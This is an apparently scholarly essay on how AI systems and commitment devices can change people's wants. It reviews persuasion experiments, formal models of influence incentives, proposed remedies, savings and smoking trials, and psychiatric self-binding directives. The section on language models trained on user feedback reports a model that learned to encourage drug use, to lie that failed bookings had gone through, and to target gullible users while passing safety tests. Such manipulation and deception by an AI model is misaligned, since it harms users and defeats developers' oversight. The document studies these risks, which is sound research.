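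Part of the result could also have arisen because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle of the scale when people rate something twice. Both groups moved in that direction. The neutral conversations probably covered both high and low ratings, so such movements could cancel out in their average. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses excluded this explanation, but an experiment that pushed people away from the middle would be more convincing.

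An AI system can also shift attitudes without arguing with anyone. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote a short essay about standardised testing, some of them with a writing assistant that the researchers had set to suggest phrases in favour of testing. Afterwards, the people who had used the assistant were more favourable to testing than those who had written alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Even assistant users who accepted none of the suggestions had shifted.

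Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes to the policy shifted less. If the suggestions had worked only by giving people information, the list should have worked about as well, unless people skimmed it. So new information probably doesn't fully explain the shift. The researchers measured only short-term effects.

In the second experiment, which covered the death penalty and three other issues, the researchers told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others just afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

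The failure of the later warning matters for Christman's test because these people kept their attitude after learning how it came about. They may have accepted the process, but most of them denied that it had influenced them at all. If a person keeps an attitude after hearing what influenced it, that doesn't show that they accept the influence. Someone would have to ask them directly whether they object to it.

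Some shifts don't last. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults wrote advice about other people's dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. On a questionnaire about their values, these people then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than people who had only read AI-written text. The differences ranged from 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale and had almost disappeared by the next task. Although the questionnaire measured values, a shift that fades so quickly is more like Alice's hunger than a change in what she cares about.

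### Experiments on wants

Two other groups of researchers measured something closer to wants. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss a recent emotional experience for five minutes with a chatbot or a human stranger. The analysis covered 944 people. Of those who had talked to the chatbot, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

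Part of this change came from new information. Before the conversation, people rated how much emotional support they expected from a chatbot, and those who then used one rated it higher afterwards. They had underestimated it, much as the woman in the earlier example had misjudged celeriac.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

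| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The growing interest in AI could again be the result of learning what it is like. The declining interest in people is harder to explain this way, because people learn nothing new about their friends by using ChatGPT for a month. Still, a person who has found one good listener may feel less need for another. Their circumstances would then have changed, but they would want a sympathetic listener as much as before. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied on what participants said they would do and did not record whom participants actually confided in.

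If people's wants change only because they learn how much they enjoy something, they should want it less as they enjoy it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where this fails. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version every weekday for four weeks.

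At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People grew sadder each week about ending their conversations, and this sadness increased slightly faster with the warm versions. At the end, those who had used a warm version were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. The warm versions did not detectably improve emotional or social health compared with the cold ones.

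People still found the warm versions a little more engaging at the end, so their greater interest in companionship is not surprising on its own. The better evidence is that sadness at parting rose while enjoyment of the warm versions fell. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Learning how enjoyable the conversations were can't explain this pattern.

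Beliefs may still have contributed. The warm versions made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious. Someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings may be sad on its behalf when they leave it, and that sadness would rest on a belief they could check. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. These results are the strongest evidence here that an AI system can change what people want, but the effects were modest, and nobody knows whether they outlasted the experiment.

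### Regret in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often such changes happen in ordinary use, or whether people mind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an observational study of real conversations with an AI assistant, looked for users who had acted under its influence. Some had sent messages the assistant drafted in personal relationships and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had acted on false beliefs the assistant had confirmed, for example by moving house or ending a relationship. Most of this second group still held the beliefs.

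The researchers found no comparable evidence that the assistant had distorted users' value judgements and led them to act on them. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because their method could detect harm only if a user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. People who regret a message can reread it and see that it doesn't sound like them. But if an assistant had gradually changed someone's values, that person would judge the change by the new values and might see nothing to regret.

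## What happens when a machine optimises for a person who changes

An objective has an influence incentive when the best way to score well on it includes changing what a person wants. The assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health had such an objective. Carroll and colleagues published a mathematical model of these cases in 2024, and later work, including Kanwal and Tran's, builds on it.

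### A model in which wants can change

AI researchers usually describe step-by-step decisions with a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, which earns a reward and affects the next state of the world. A single fixed reward function supplies all the rewards. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well, so their model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
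- Θ, the person's possible states of mind, each written θ
- A, the actions the system can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to state of mind θ′, given the present ones and the action
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in state of mind θ gives to a step

The system's actions affect the person's state of mind, θ, and so affect how the person will judge its later actions. The same person may also give the same step different rewards in different states of mind. If one plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the system can follow that plan. Otherwise someone has to decide which of those reward functions should count.

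Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows all these reward functions and how its actions would change them. Real systems don't know this, but the question remains even for a system that does, so better data alone would not settle it.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he remains one for as long as the system keeps showing it. If it stops, he goes back to his original state of mind. Bob would rate the two actions as follows:

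| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the developers score each step by what Bob wants at that step. The first showing scores −100, because Bob is still his original self when it happens, and each later showing scores +100.

| Number of steps | Show content every time | Do nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
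| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

With three or more steps, the best plan is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time roughly follow this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

A stronger objection from the original Bob would only raise the number of steps needed for conversion to come out ahead. If the first showing scored −C, then over H steps conversion would score 100(H − 1) − C and doing nothing would score 10H. Conversion scores higher once H is greater than (C + 100) ÷ 90. Even if C were 10,000, that would take only 113 steps. The original Bob could try to set C high enough to protect himself over any number of steps, but the converted Bob could raise his own figures in reply. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

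The paper also describes Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she rates a nudge at −100, but once she has some energy she rates it at 100. These figures and all her others match Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only these figures has to treat the two cases alike.

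The model leaves out how each change comes about, which seems to be what distinguishes the two cases. Bob might object to a recommender drawing him into conspiracy theories, while Diana may have hired the trainer to push her. These are preferences about preference change, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions cannot express them directly.

### Scoring by what the person wanted at first

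The developers could protect Bob by using only his initial wants. Three showings would then score −300 and doing nothing would score 30, so the system would leave him alone.

But Bob may already be a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn what he wants. The system would then keep showing him the content. If he recovered, it would convert him again, because it would still be using his old ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because he will ask for more of the same as long as he is converted.

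Lock-in can also affect harmless tastes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who likes delivering finished dishes and doesn't care about handling onions. Players come to enjoy whatever they do. If the robot's score depends on the player's initial tastes, it has an incentive to keep the player away from the onions, in case the player starts to like them. If the score depends on the player's tastes at each moment, the robot has an incentive to make the player love onions, because each dish needs three of them and so gives an onion lover more to enjoy. The robot may block the plates until the player switches to onions.

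Using only initial wants can make a person miserable as well. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He won't pursue it by himself, but his assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. The best plan according to his initial wants is to encourage him at every step. He would then rate his life at −10 per step, but the assistant would have no reason to stop, because those ratings don't count.

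A system that ignores a person's later wants can still have a reason to change them. In Derek's case, the system can fulfil his ambition only by giving him a life that makes him lose it.

An assistant that scored each moment by what Derek wanted at that moment would leave him alone, which is better if his happiness is what matters. But he wanted to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy, so he could complain that the assistant had given up on what he cared about most.

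### Eight rules

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring what a system does. Most of these rules resemble views philosophers have defended about whose wants should count.

| Whose wants score the outcome | The case for it | How it fails | Similar view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's wants at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob | A good life is one in which people have what they want at the time |
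| Their final wants | People judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob even if there is only one step | The later self decides |
| Their initial wants | The system gains nothing from later approval | Locks Bob in and makes Derek miserable | The earlier self may bind the later one |
| The wants they would have had at each moment without the AI | People can still grow, but the AI gains nothing by steering them | Makes Derek miserable and ignores improvements the AI helped with | It matters how a change came about |
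| Their wants at each moment, as long as the AI doesn't alter how those wants develop | Rules out influence | Rules out welcome influence too, and often permits only inaction | A stricter form of the same view |
| Their present wants, for the next step only | The system can't plan to profit from changed wants | Shows clickbait and encourages Derek | The present self decides |
| One chosen set of wants | If we know which wants are right, we should use them | Someone has to choose, and the system may still move the person away from them | Informed preferences |
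| Every set of wants they could come to have, each with a veto | No version of the person ends up worse off than without the AI | Often permits only inaction | All selves count |

Using final wants gives a system the most freedom to influence people. If it shows Bob the content once, he ends up converted and rates that step at 100, compared with 10 if it does nothing. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this rule, because people rate a reply after reading it. A reply that flatters them or hides something from them can therefore get a higher rating.

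We can also apply Pettigrew's weighted average, which is not among the eight, to Bob. Doing nothing is worth 10 per step, since he stays as he is. If his present self has weight w and his later self has weight 1 − w, conversion is worth −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w per step. The system should therefore convert him if w is below 0.45. With equal weights it would leave him alone, but slightly more weight on his later self would reverse the answer.

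The last rule in the table is the strictest. Carroll and colleagues call a plan unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. The system then looks for one that no other unambiguously desirable plan improves on. If the cautious Alice and the Alice who cares less about her health would both enjoy a tastier salad, the assistant may suggest one.

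In Bob's case, the original Bob vetoes every plan that includes conspiracy content, so the rule permits only inaction. The converted Bob rates inaction at −100 per step, but he can't veto it, because the rule compares every plan with inaction. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction therefore always passes, and that in practice the rule would often recommend nothing else. The more a person could change, the more possible selves can veto a plan. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that where it permits nothing useful, developers might reconsider whether to build the system.

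It is also unclear what doing nothing means for an assistant. If Alice asks for a burger and gets no reply, she may go hungry or phone the restaurant, and either could affect what she wants next. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction can be hard to define in practice.

### Looking less far ahead, or further

A shorter planning horizon prevents some kinds of influence, as it did for Bob when the system planned only one or two steps ahead. A system that plans three steps ahead can't learn a form of persuasion that takes ten. It also has less time to make up for what it loses at first by changing someone.

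Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about this second effect. It applies when a person can change only once and can't change back, and the system scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment. If the changed person would give higher average rewards in the long run, then over a long enough horizon the highest-scoring plan always involves changing them.

However, a short horizon can leave out the harm that influence does later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader rates a good news story 3 and their first piece of clickbait 5. The clickbait disillusions them, and they rate everything afterwards 1.

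| Plan | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Good stories only | 3 | 12 |
| Clickbait from the start | 5 | 8 |
| Clickbait at the last step only | 5 | 14 |

A system that plans one step ahead shows clickbait every time, while one that plans four steps ahead holds it back until the last step, when the reader's disillusionment no longer affects its score. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their own clickbait example. They report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon helps when influence eventually annoys people, but in cases like Bob's, influence makes people easier to please, and a longer horizon lets the system score higher by influencing them.

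### Language models trained on user feedback

The invented examples of Bob and Derek show only that such incentives can exist. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a real language model would learn to act on these incentives. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved well in almost all their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Over several rounds, the researchers trained it towards replies the users liked and away from those they disliked.

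The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When users said they were tempted by drugs or violence, it encouraged them. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It also agreed with extreme political opinions.

These results mostly show a model exploiting feedback without changing what anyone wants for its own sake. The users tempted by drugs already wanted them, and the users with failed bookings had false beliefs. A fourth scenario is closer to Bob's. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the model more highly afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

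In another version of the drugs and violence scenario, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

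Two attempted remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples to training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so a short horizon gave little protection. Real users may be less willing than the simulated ones to reward bad advice, but the 2% result suggests that a small minority who do could be enough.

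### Scoring by the wants a person would have had anyway

Some researchers have tried to remove the incentive by comparing how a person changes with the system to how they would have changed without it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed predicting how a recommender would change its users before releasing it. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to simulate how the same users would respond to a new recommender.

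To decide which changes were natural, the researchers compared them with the changes that would occur if a recommender picked items at random. The ideal comparison would have been with people who could see all the available content and choose freely, but no such people exist. The researchers then trained a new recommender on the sum of three scores, which measured how engaging its choices were by users' current preferences, their starting preferences and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

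| Recommender that plans ahead | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on current preferences | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender pushed users towards tastes that made their choices easier to predict. What it showed them had slightly negative value by the preferences they started with. The second got about 30% less engagement but kept users' tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been.

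These users were simulated, and the researchers designed them so that a recommender would gain by shifting their tastes. The second recommender also did well on the measures it was trained to improve, so the results show that the method can work as intended, but they don't show that people would be happier with it. As Ashton and Franklin objected, such a penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome. A large enough gain in engagement can still outweigh the penalty.

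Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, go further by giving the system no credit for anything it achieves through changing the person. In their example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues score each plan as if the person had stayed on the path, so the robot gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way round.

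But if the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way. It has no reason to push anyone into the river, but also no reason to help them out. Similarly, a recommender trained like this would gain nothing by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist or by helping him stop being one.

Farquhar and colleagues call preferences a "delicate" part of the world because they are easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what they should be. Their method scores a system by the preferences the person would have had if the system had taken some default action. This protects Bob but not Derek. If his assistant did nothing, Derek would still dream of being a poet, so the method gives the assistant full credit for making him one, even though this also makes him miserable.

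Farquhar and colleagues accept that side effects remain, and that their method is safe only if preferences are unlikely to go wrong without a deliberate push. In their simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. A person who finds radicalising content the most interesting could drift in the same way. Developers also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

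### Preventing the system from choosing what it learns

An assistant that learns what a person wants while acting can also affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such an assistant to a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and as a doctor 1. A child who knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor scores more by asking the mother.

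Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable, because the learner can push the result in a chosen direction. The child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced the reward by 1, since 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. Yet that loss makes the child worse off by either goal.

A learner may also avoid asking. In one simulation, both parents would have answered "doctor", but until the learner asked, it gave the two goals equal weight. It went straight for the banker's money, which was worth 5, half of 10, under that weighting. An assistant with the same fault might not ask Alice at breakfast whether she still wants her rule, and instead wait until midnight, when her answer would be easier to satisfy.

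To prevent this, Armstrong and colleagues first require that the learner's actions make no difference to the expected result. If each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, the child can't improve the odds by choosing whom to ask. This requirement is like the averaging test and has a similar gap. Suppose a coin decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if its side loses instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the choice passes the test. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will choose to be rewarded for losing.

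Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a stricter condition: the result must depend only on facts that the system can't affect. Developers can meet it by telling the system to pursue the goal that someone would have written down in an hour's time if the system had never been switched on. The system can't change what that person would have written, even by writing a message itself.

But this is a serious limitation for someone who changes. If Alice revises her rule after a useful talk with her assistant, the assistant should ignore the revision unless she would have made it anyway. Armstrong and colleagues say that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers would have to decide in advance how the system learns, even though Alice may later want to change it.

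### Limits on how much a person may change

Since Kanwal and Tran regard some influence as inevitable, they propose limits on it. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, but only through plans that meet certain constraints. Three of these concern the person's preferences:

- Coherence: the total conflict between their short-term wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit.
- Later endorsement: their dissatisfaction when they look back at the end stays below a limit.
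- Amount of influence: their preferences stay close enough to where they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention.

Kanwal and Tran add that the system should not make people's factual errors worse. When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

Several constraints are better than any single test. The converted Bob might well pass the first two, since he could be consistent in his new views and glad to have them. The limit on influence could still protect him, and so could the rule about factual errors if the content is false.

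How well the limit on influence works depends on how it is calculated. Kanwal and Tran measure how far the person is from the baseline at each step, add up these distances and require the total to stay within a budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original Bob is at 0 and the fully converted Bob is at 1. The total is 10 if a system moves him to 0.1 for 100 steps, and also 10 if it converts him completely for 10 steps. A slight, lasting change can therefore use as much of the budget as a complete but temporary one.

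They add a second limit, which would distinguish these two cases. They describe it as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment. A strict limit would therefore also forbid a large change that took years and that the person welcomed throughout.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the limits. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor could be compared with a human one, since students expect a tutor to change them. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and would remain one without help, his recovery would count as influence under this baseline.

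Kanwal and Tran let designers choose the baseline, the limits and how to measure distance and conflict, and acknowledge that these choices involve value judgements. A company that profits from Bob's viewing could therefore decide how far its recommender may change him.

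## Whether people gain from binding themselves

Alice set herself a rule about fast food. Whether an assistant should enforce such rules depends partly on whether people who bind themselves end up better off, which economists have tested with savers, smokers, gym members and phone users. "Better off" can mean that people did what they had planned, which is the earlier self's standard, or that they were glad afterwards, which is the later self's.

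### Savings accounts with a lock or a penalty

In the best-known trial, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines that offered 710 randomly chosen clients a new account. It paid the same interest as an ordinary one, but the bank would not release the money until a date or a total that the client had set. The bank allowed exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, with documents as proof. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) opened an account.

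After a year, savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group chosen for the offer than in a control group, or about 80% of what clients had held at the start. But only about half of those who opened an account made a second deposit, so a fairly small number of active savers probably produced most of the gain.

The clients wanted a larger balance when they signed, and there is some evidence that they still wanted it later. By the end of the year, 110 accounts with a goal date had matured, and in 109 cases the client chose to keep the money in the scheme. However, half of all the new accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, about $2, so some of these clients may not have cared either way.

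In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested a stricter account, also in the Philippines. Clients promised to make regular deposits and chose a penalty that would go to charity if they fell three deposits behind. About 27% of those offered the account signed up. The control group saved an average of 27 pesos, and the offer raised average savings by 429 pesos. But 63 of the 114 people who signed up (55%) defaulted and owed a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

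Bad luck probably explains some of these defaults, but 35 of the 63 defaulters never made another deposit after opening the account. Defaults caused by emergencies would have been spread more evenly over the months. John thinks a more likely explanation is that the penalties were too small. About 80% of clients had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed for their goal.

A penalty that is too small can be worse than none. The wine owner in Elster's example needed a penalty above 0.5 to make her wait. With a penalty of 0.3, she would still drink the wine early and suffer the penalty too.

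Two thirds of the clients who completed their plans asked for another contract, which suggests that they approved of the first one in hindsight. Those who defaulted mostly lost money and saved little. Clients with less say over their household's spending defaulted more often, so some may have given in to their families rather than to their own later wants.

### Smokers who risked their own money

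Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the bank that had offered the locked accounts to test a contract for smokers. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered a randomly chosen group a six-month account, into which they paid money they would otherwise have spent on cigarettes. If a urine test at the end found nicotine, the whole balance went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up, and they deposited an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. Two thirds of them failed the test and lost their money.

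Even so, smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those in a control group. If the whole difference came from the 11 percent who signed, the contract caused about 27 of every 100 signers to pass (3 ÷ 11). Another 7 would have passed anyway, and 66 lost their deposits.

The bank then gave everyone a surprise test at twelve months, after the contract had ended. People who had been offered the contract were still 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass. This is better evidence of a gain than the first result, because no one still stood to lose money by smoking.

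The research centre J-PAL notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the regular visits staff made to some signers to collect deposits. If the visits caused most of the effect, regular contact might help people nearly as much as a penalty, without costing them money when they fail.

### Limits on phone use

In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) also let a random group of them set daily limits on their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so a person who reached one usually couldn't override it at once, but someone who had truly changed their mind would have to wait only one night.

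*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later account of the trial, reports that 89% of this group used the limits, although nobody paid them to. Over twelve weeks, the group spent 22 minutes a day less on social media and similar apps than the control group, or 16% less. They also said their actual use had moved closer to their ideal. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks.

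People state their ideal in a calm moment, while filling in a survey. The payment seems to be better evidence of a gain, because people were paying to keep a tool that had already had the chance to block them. But the limits had no clear effect on overall well-being. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideals, and Allcott and colleagues expect a limit feature would have had less effect without this help.

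They also paid some participants to use these apps less for three weeks. Six weeks after the payments ended, those participants were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. A temporary restriction can therefore weaken a habit. This is usually welcome, but it makes a person's later approval of the restriction harder to interpret, because the restriction may have helped to produce that approval, as Elster said of upbringing.

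### Self-knowledge or confusion

A person who asks to be bound seems to know something about their own weaknesses. Mariana Carrera and colleagues tested this assumption with 1,248 gym members in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022). They let members choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited the gym a certain number of times in four weeks. The only good reason to choose the second option is to bind oneself. Many people chose it, and the contracts increased their visits.

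The researchers also offered a contract that paid $80 only if people went to the gym *less* than a certain amount. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Both contracts are unlikely to serve the same person's plans. When the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency, fewer wanted a contract, although we would expect self-knowledge to increase demand. Carrera and colleagues concluded that many choices reflected confusion or error, and estimated that offering the contracts made people worse off on average.

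Allcott and colleagues think this worry applies less to their own trial. Their participants repeatedly set limits and kept them for twelve weeks, while the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. People who used the limits were also more likely to report self-control problems in other ways, a link that Carrera and colleagues did not find. Their argument seems right, and it suggests that a request to be bound is more credible once the person has lived with the restriction for a while.

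### Why so few people commit

For most of these offers, only a minority of people accepted, and few companies sell anything similar. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) calculates what a commitment is worth to someone who puts off a task.

In Laibson's example, a task takes between $0 and $40 worth of a person's time, depending on how busy the day is, and each day of delay costs $5. The person gives future costs only 70% of the weight of present ones, and knows this. If they commit to doing the task tomorrow, it will cost $20 on average. If they don't commit, his model implies that they will do it on the first day when it costs less than about $14.70. Their average total, including the cost of delay, is about $16.

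| | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| Commits to doing the task tomorrow | $20 |
| Stays free and tends to procrastinate | about $16 |
| Stays free and never procrastinates | $15 |

Procrastination costs this person only about $1, whereas committing would cost about $4, because the task might fall on a busy day. Commitment is worthwhile with other figures, but Laibson finds that even a small charge or some hassle is often enough to make it not worthwhile. People who underestimate their own bias see even less reason to commit.

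Others may delay because they overestimate how much free time they will have. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, showed people how many tasks they had put off the week before, which substantially reduced further delays among those who had put tasks off. They classified 39% of the procrastinators as mainly too optimistic about their future free time, 25% as biased towards the present, and 21% as both. An assistant can correct the optimists' factual mistake by showing them their own record, without restricting them.

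In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita (2022) measured how well people judge their need for a commitment. Participants earned 50 cents for each row of blurred Greek letters they copied correctly, while YouTube videos tempted them to stop. Beforehand, they said how much they would pay to have the videos removed, and 40% offered something. A random draw left most of them with the videos anyway, so the researchers could compare each offer with what the person actually lost.

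By this measure, 19% had offered too much and 48% too little. When the researchers also counted the effort of resisting, the figures were 17% and 24%. In money alone, people who offered too little lost nearly five times as much in total as those who offered too much. The task lasted only fifteen minutes, but the result suggests an assistant should worry about both errors, and perhaps more about people who never ask for help.

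The trials define a gain in different ways:

| What people bound | Take-up | What counted as a gain | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings, with a lock | 28% | A higher balance | Earlier self, with some support from renewals |
| Savings, with a penalty | 27% | Completing the plan | Earlier self, and later self for those who signed again |
| Smoking | 11% | Passing a nicotine test | Earlier self at six months, later self at twelve |
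| Phone use | 89% | Less use, closer to the person's ideal | Calm self, and later self for those who would pay to continue |
| Gym visits | Varied with the target | Estimated benefit minus cost | Earlier self, as the researchers modelled it |
| Videos during work | 40% would pay | Earnings saved, compared with the price | Actual losses |

None of these trials compared the same person's view of a restriction before, during and after it applied. The trials support offering people restrictions they can set themselves, but an average gain doesn't show that a particular person's instruction should be enforced when that person objects.

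### Psychiatric self-binding directives

In medicine, a self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, is an instruction that someone with a recurring mental illness writes while well. Suppose Rosa has bipolar disorder, and her manic episodes begin with a week of little sleep and heavy spending. At that stage she feels wonderful and refuses help. Her directive describes these signs and asks her doctors to admit and treat her when the signs appear, even if she objects.

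Rosa's mania resembles Alice's midnight hunger, because Rosa expects to return to her usual view afterwards. But she has much more at stake. She could lose her savings or her job because of an episode, and enforcing the directive could mean locking her in a ward and giving her drugs against her will.

It is also hard to decide when to act. Doctors generally respect a refusal from a patient who has capacity, the ability to understand and weigh the decision. Rosa may still have capacity when the first signs appear. If her doctors act then, they overrule a competent refusal, but if they wait until she has lost capacity, she may already have spent the money.

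The Netherlands has recognised self-binding directives in law since 2008, and replaced the original rules with a new act on compulsory mental health care in 2020. Anyone aged 16 or over who has capacity can draw up a directive with their clinician. It must state the circumstances in which compulsory care should begin, what the care may include and how long it may last. The person can change or withdraw it while they have capacity. If those circumstances arise and the person objects, the care needs a judge's authorisation.

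Many people with bipolar disorder support self-binding directives. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in Britain who said they had the diagnosis. Of these, 82% supported the directives, 12% rejected them and the rest were unsure. Most supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Some opponents said their thinking during an episode was still valid, and others raised human rights concerns or doubted that services would follow a directive properly.

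These people had chosen to answer an online survey, and most were presumably well at the time, so the result mainly shows what the earlier self wants. Later judgements of compulsory treatment are less favourable. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009) interviewed patients in England a year after a compulsory admission, and only 40% thought it had been justified. Those patients had not asked for admission in advance, so people with directives might be more grateful, but doctors can't assume they will be.

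As of 2026, nobody in England can make a binding directive like Rosa's. Adults can refuse a treatment in advance under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, but they can't require doctors to provide one. The Mental Health Act 2025 introduces "advance choice documents", in which people record their wishes about future mental health care. Services will have to help people write them, and clinicians will have to consider them. Rosa could ask for early admission in such a document, but her doctors could detain her only if she met the usual legal tests. The government planned to bring the Act into force in stages over about ten years.

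Washington State goes further by letting people make a directive that they cannot revoke while they lack capacity. They can use it to agree to up to 14 days in hospital. Such a directive protects Rosa once she has lost capacity, but not during the first week, when she most wanted help.

### Dementia and the earlier self

Rosa will probably recover and be able to say whether the directive helped her. A person with advanced dementia won't.

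The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this problem in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed reading a mystery novel, although she seemed to jump around in it at random, and she painted much the same picture over and over. Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

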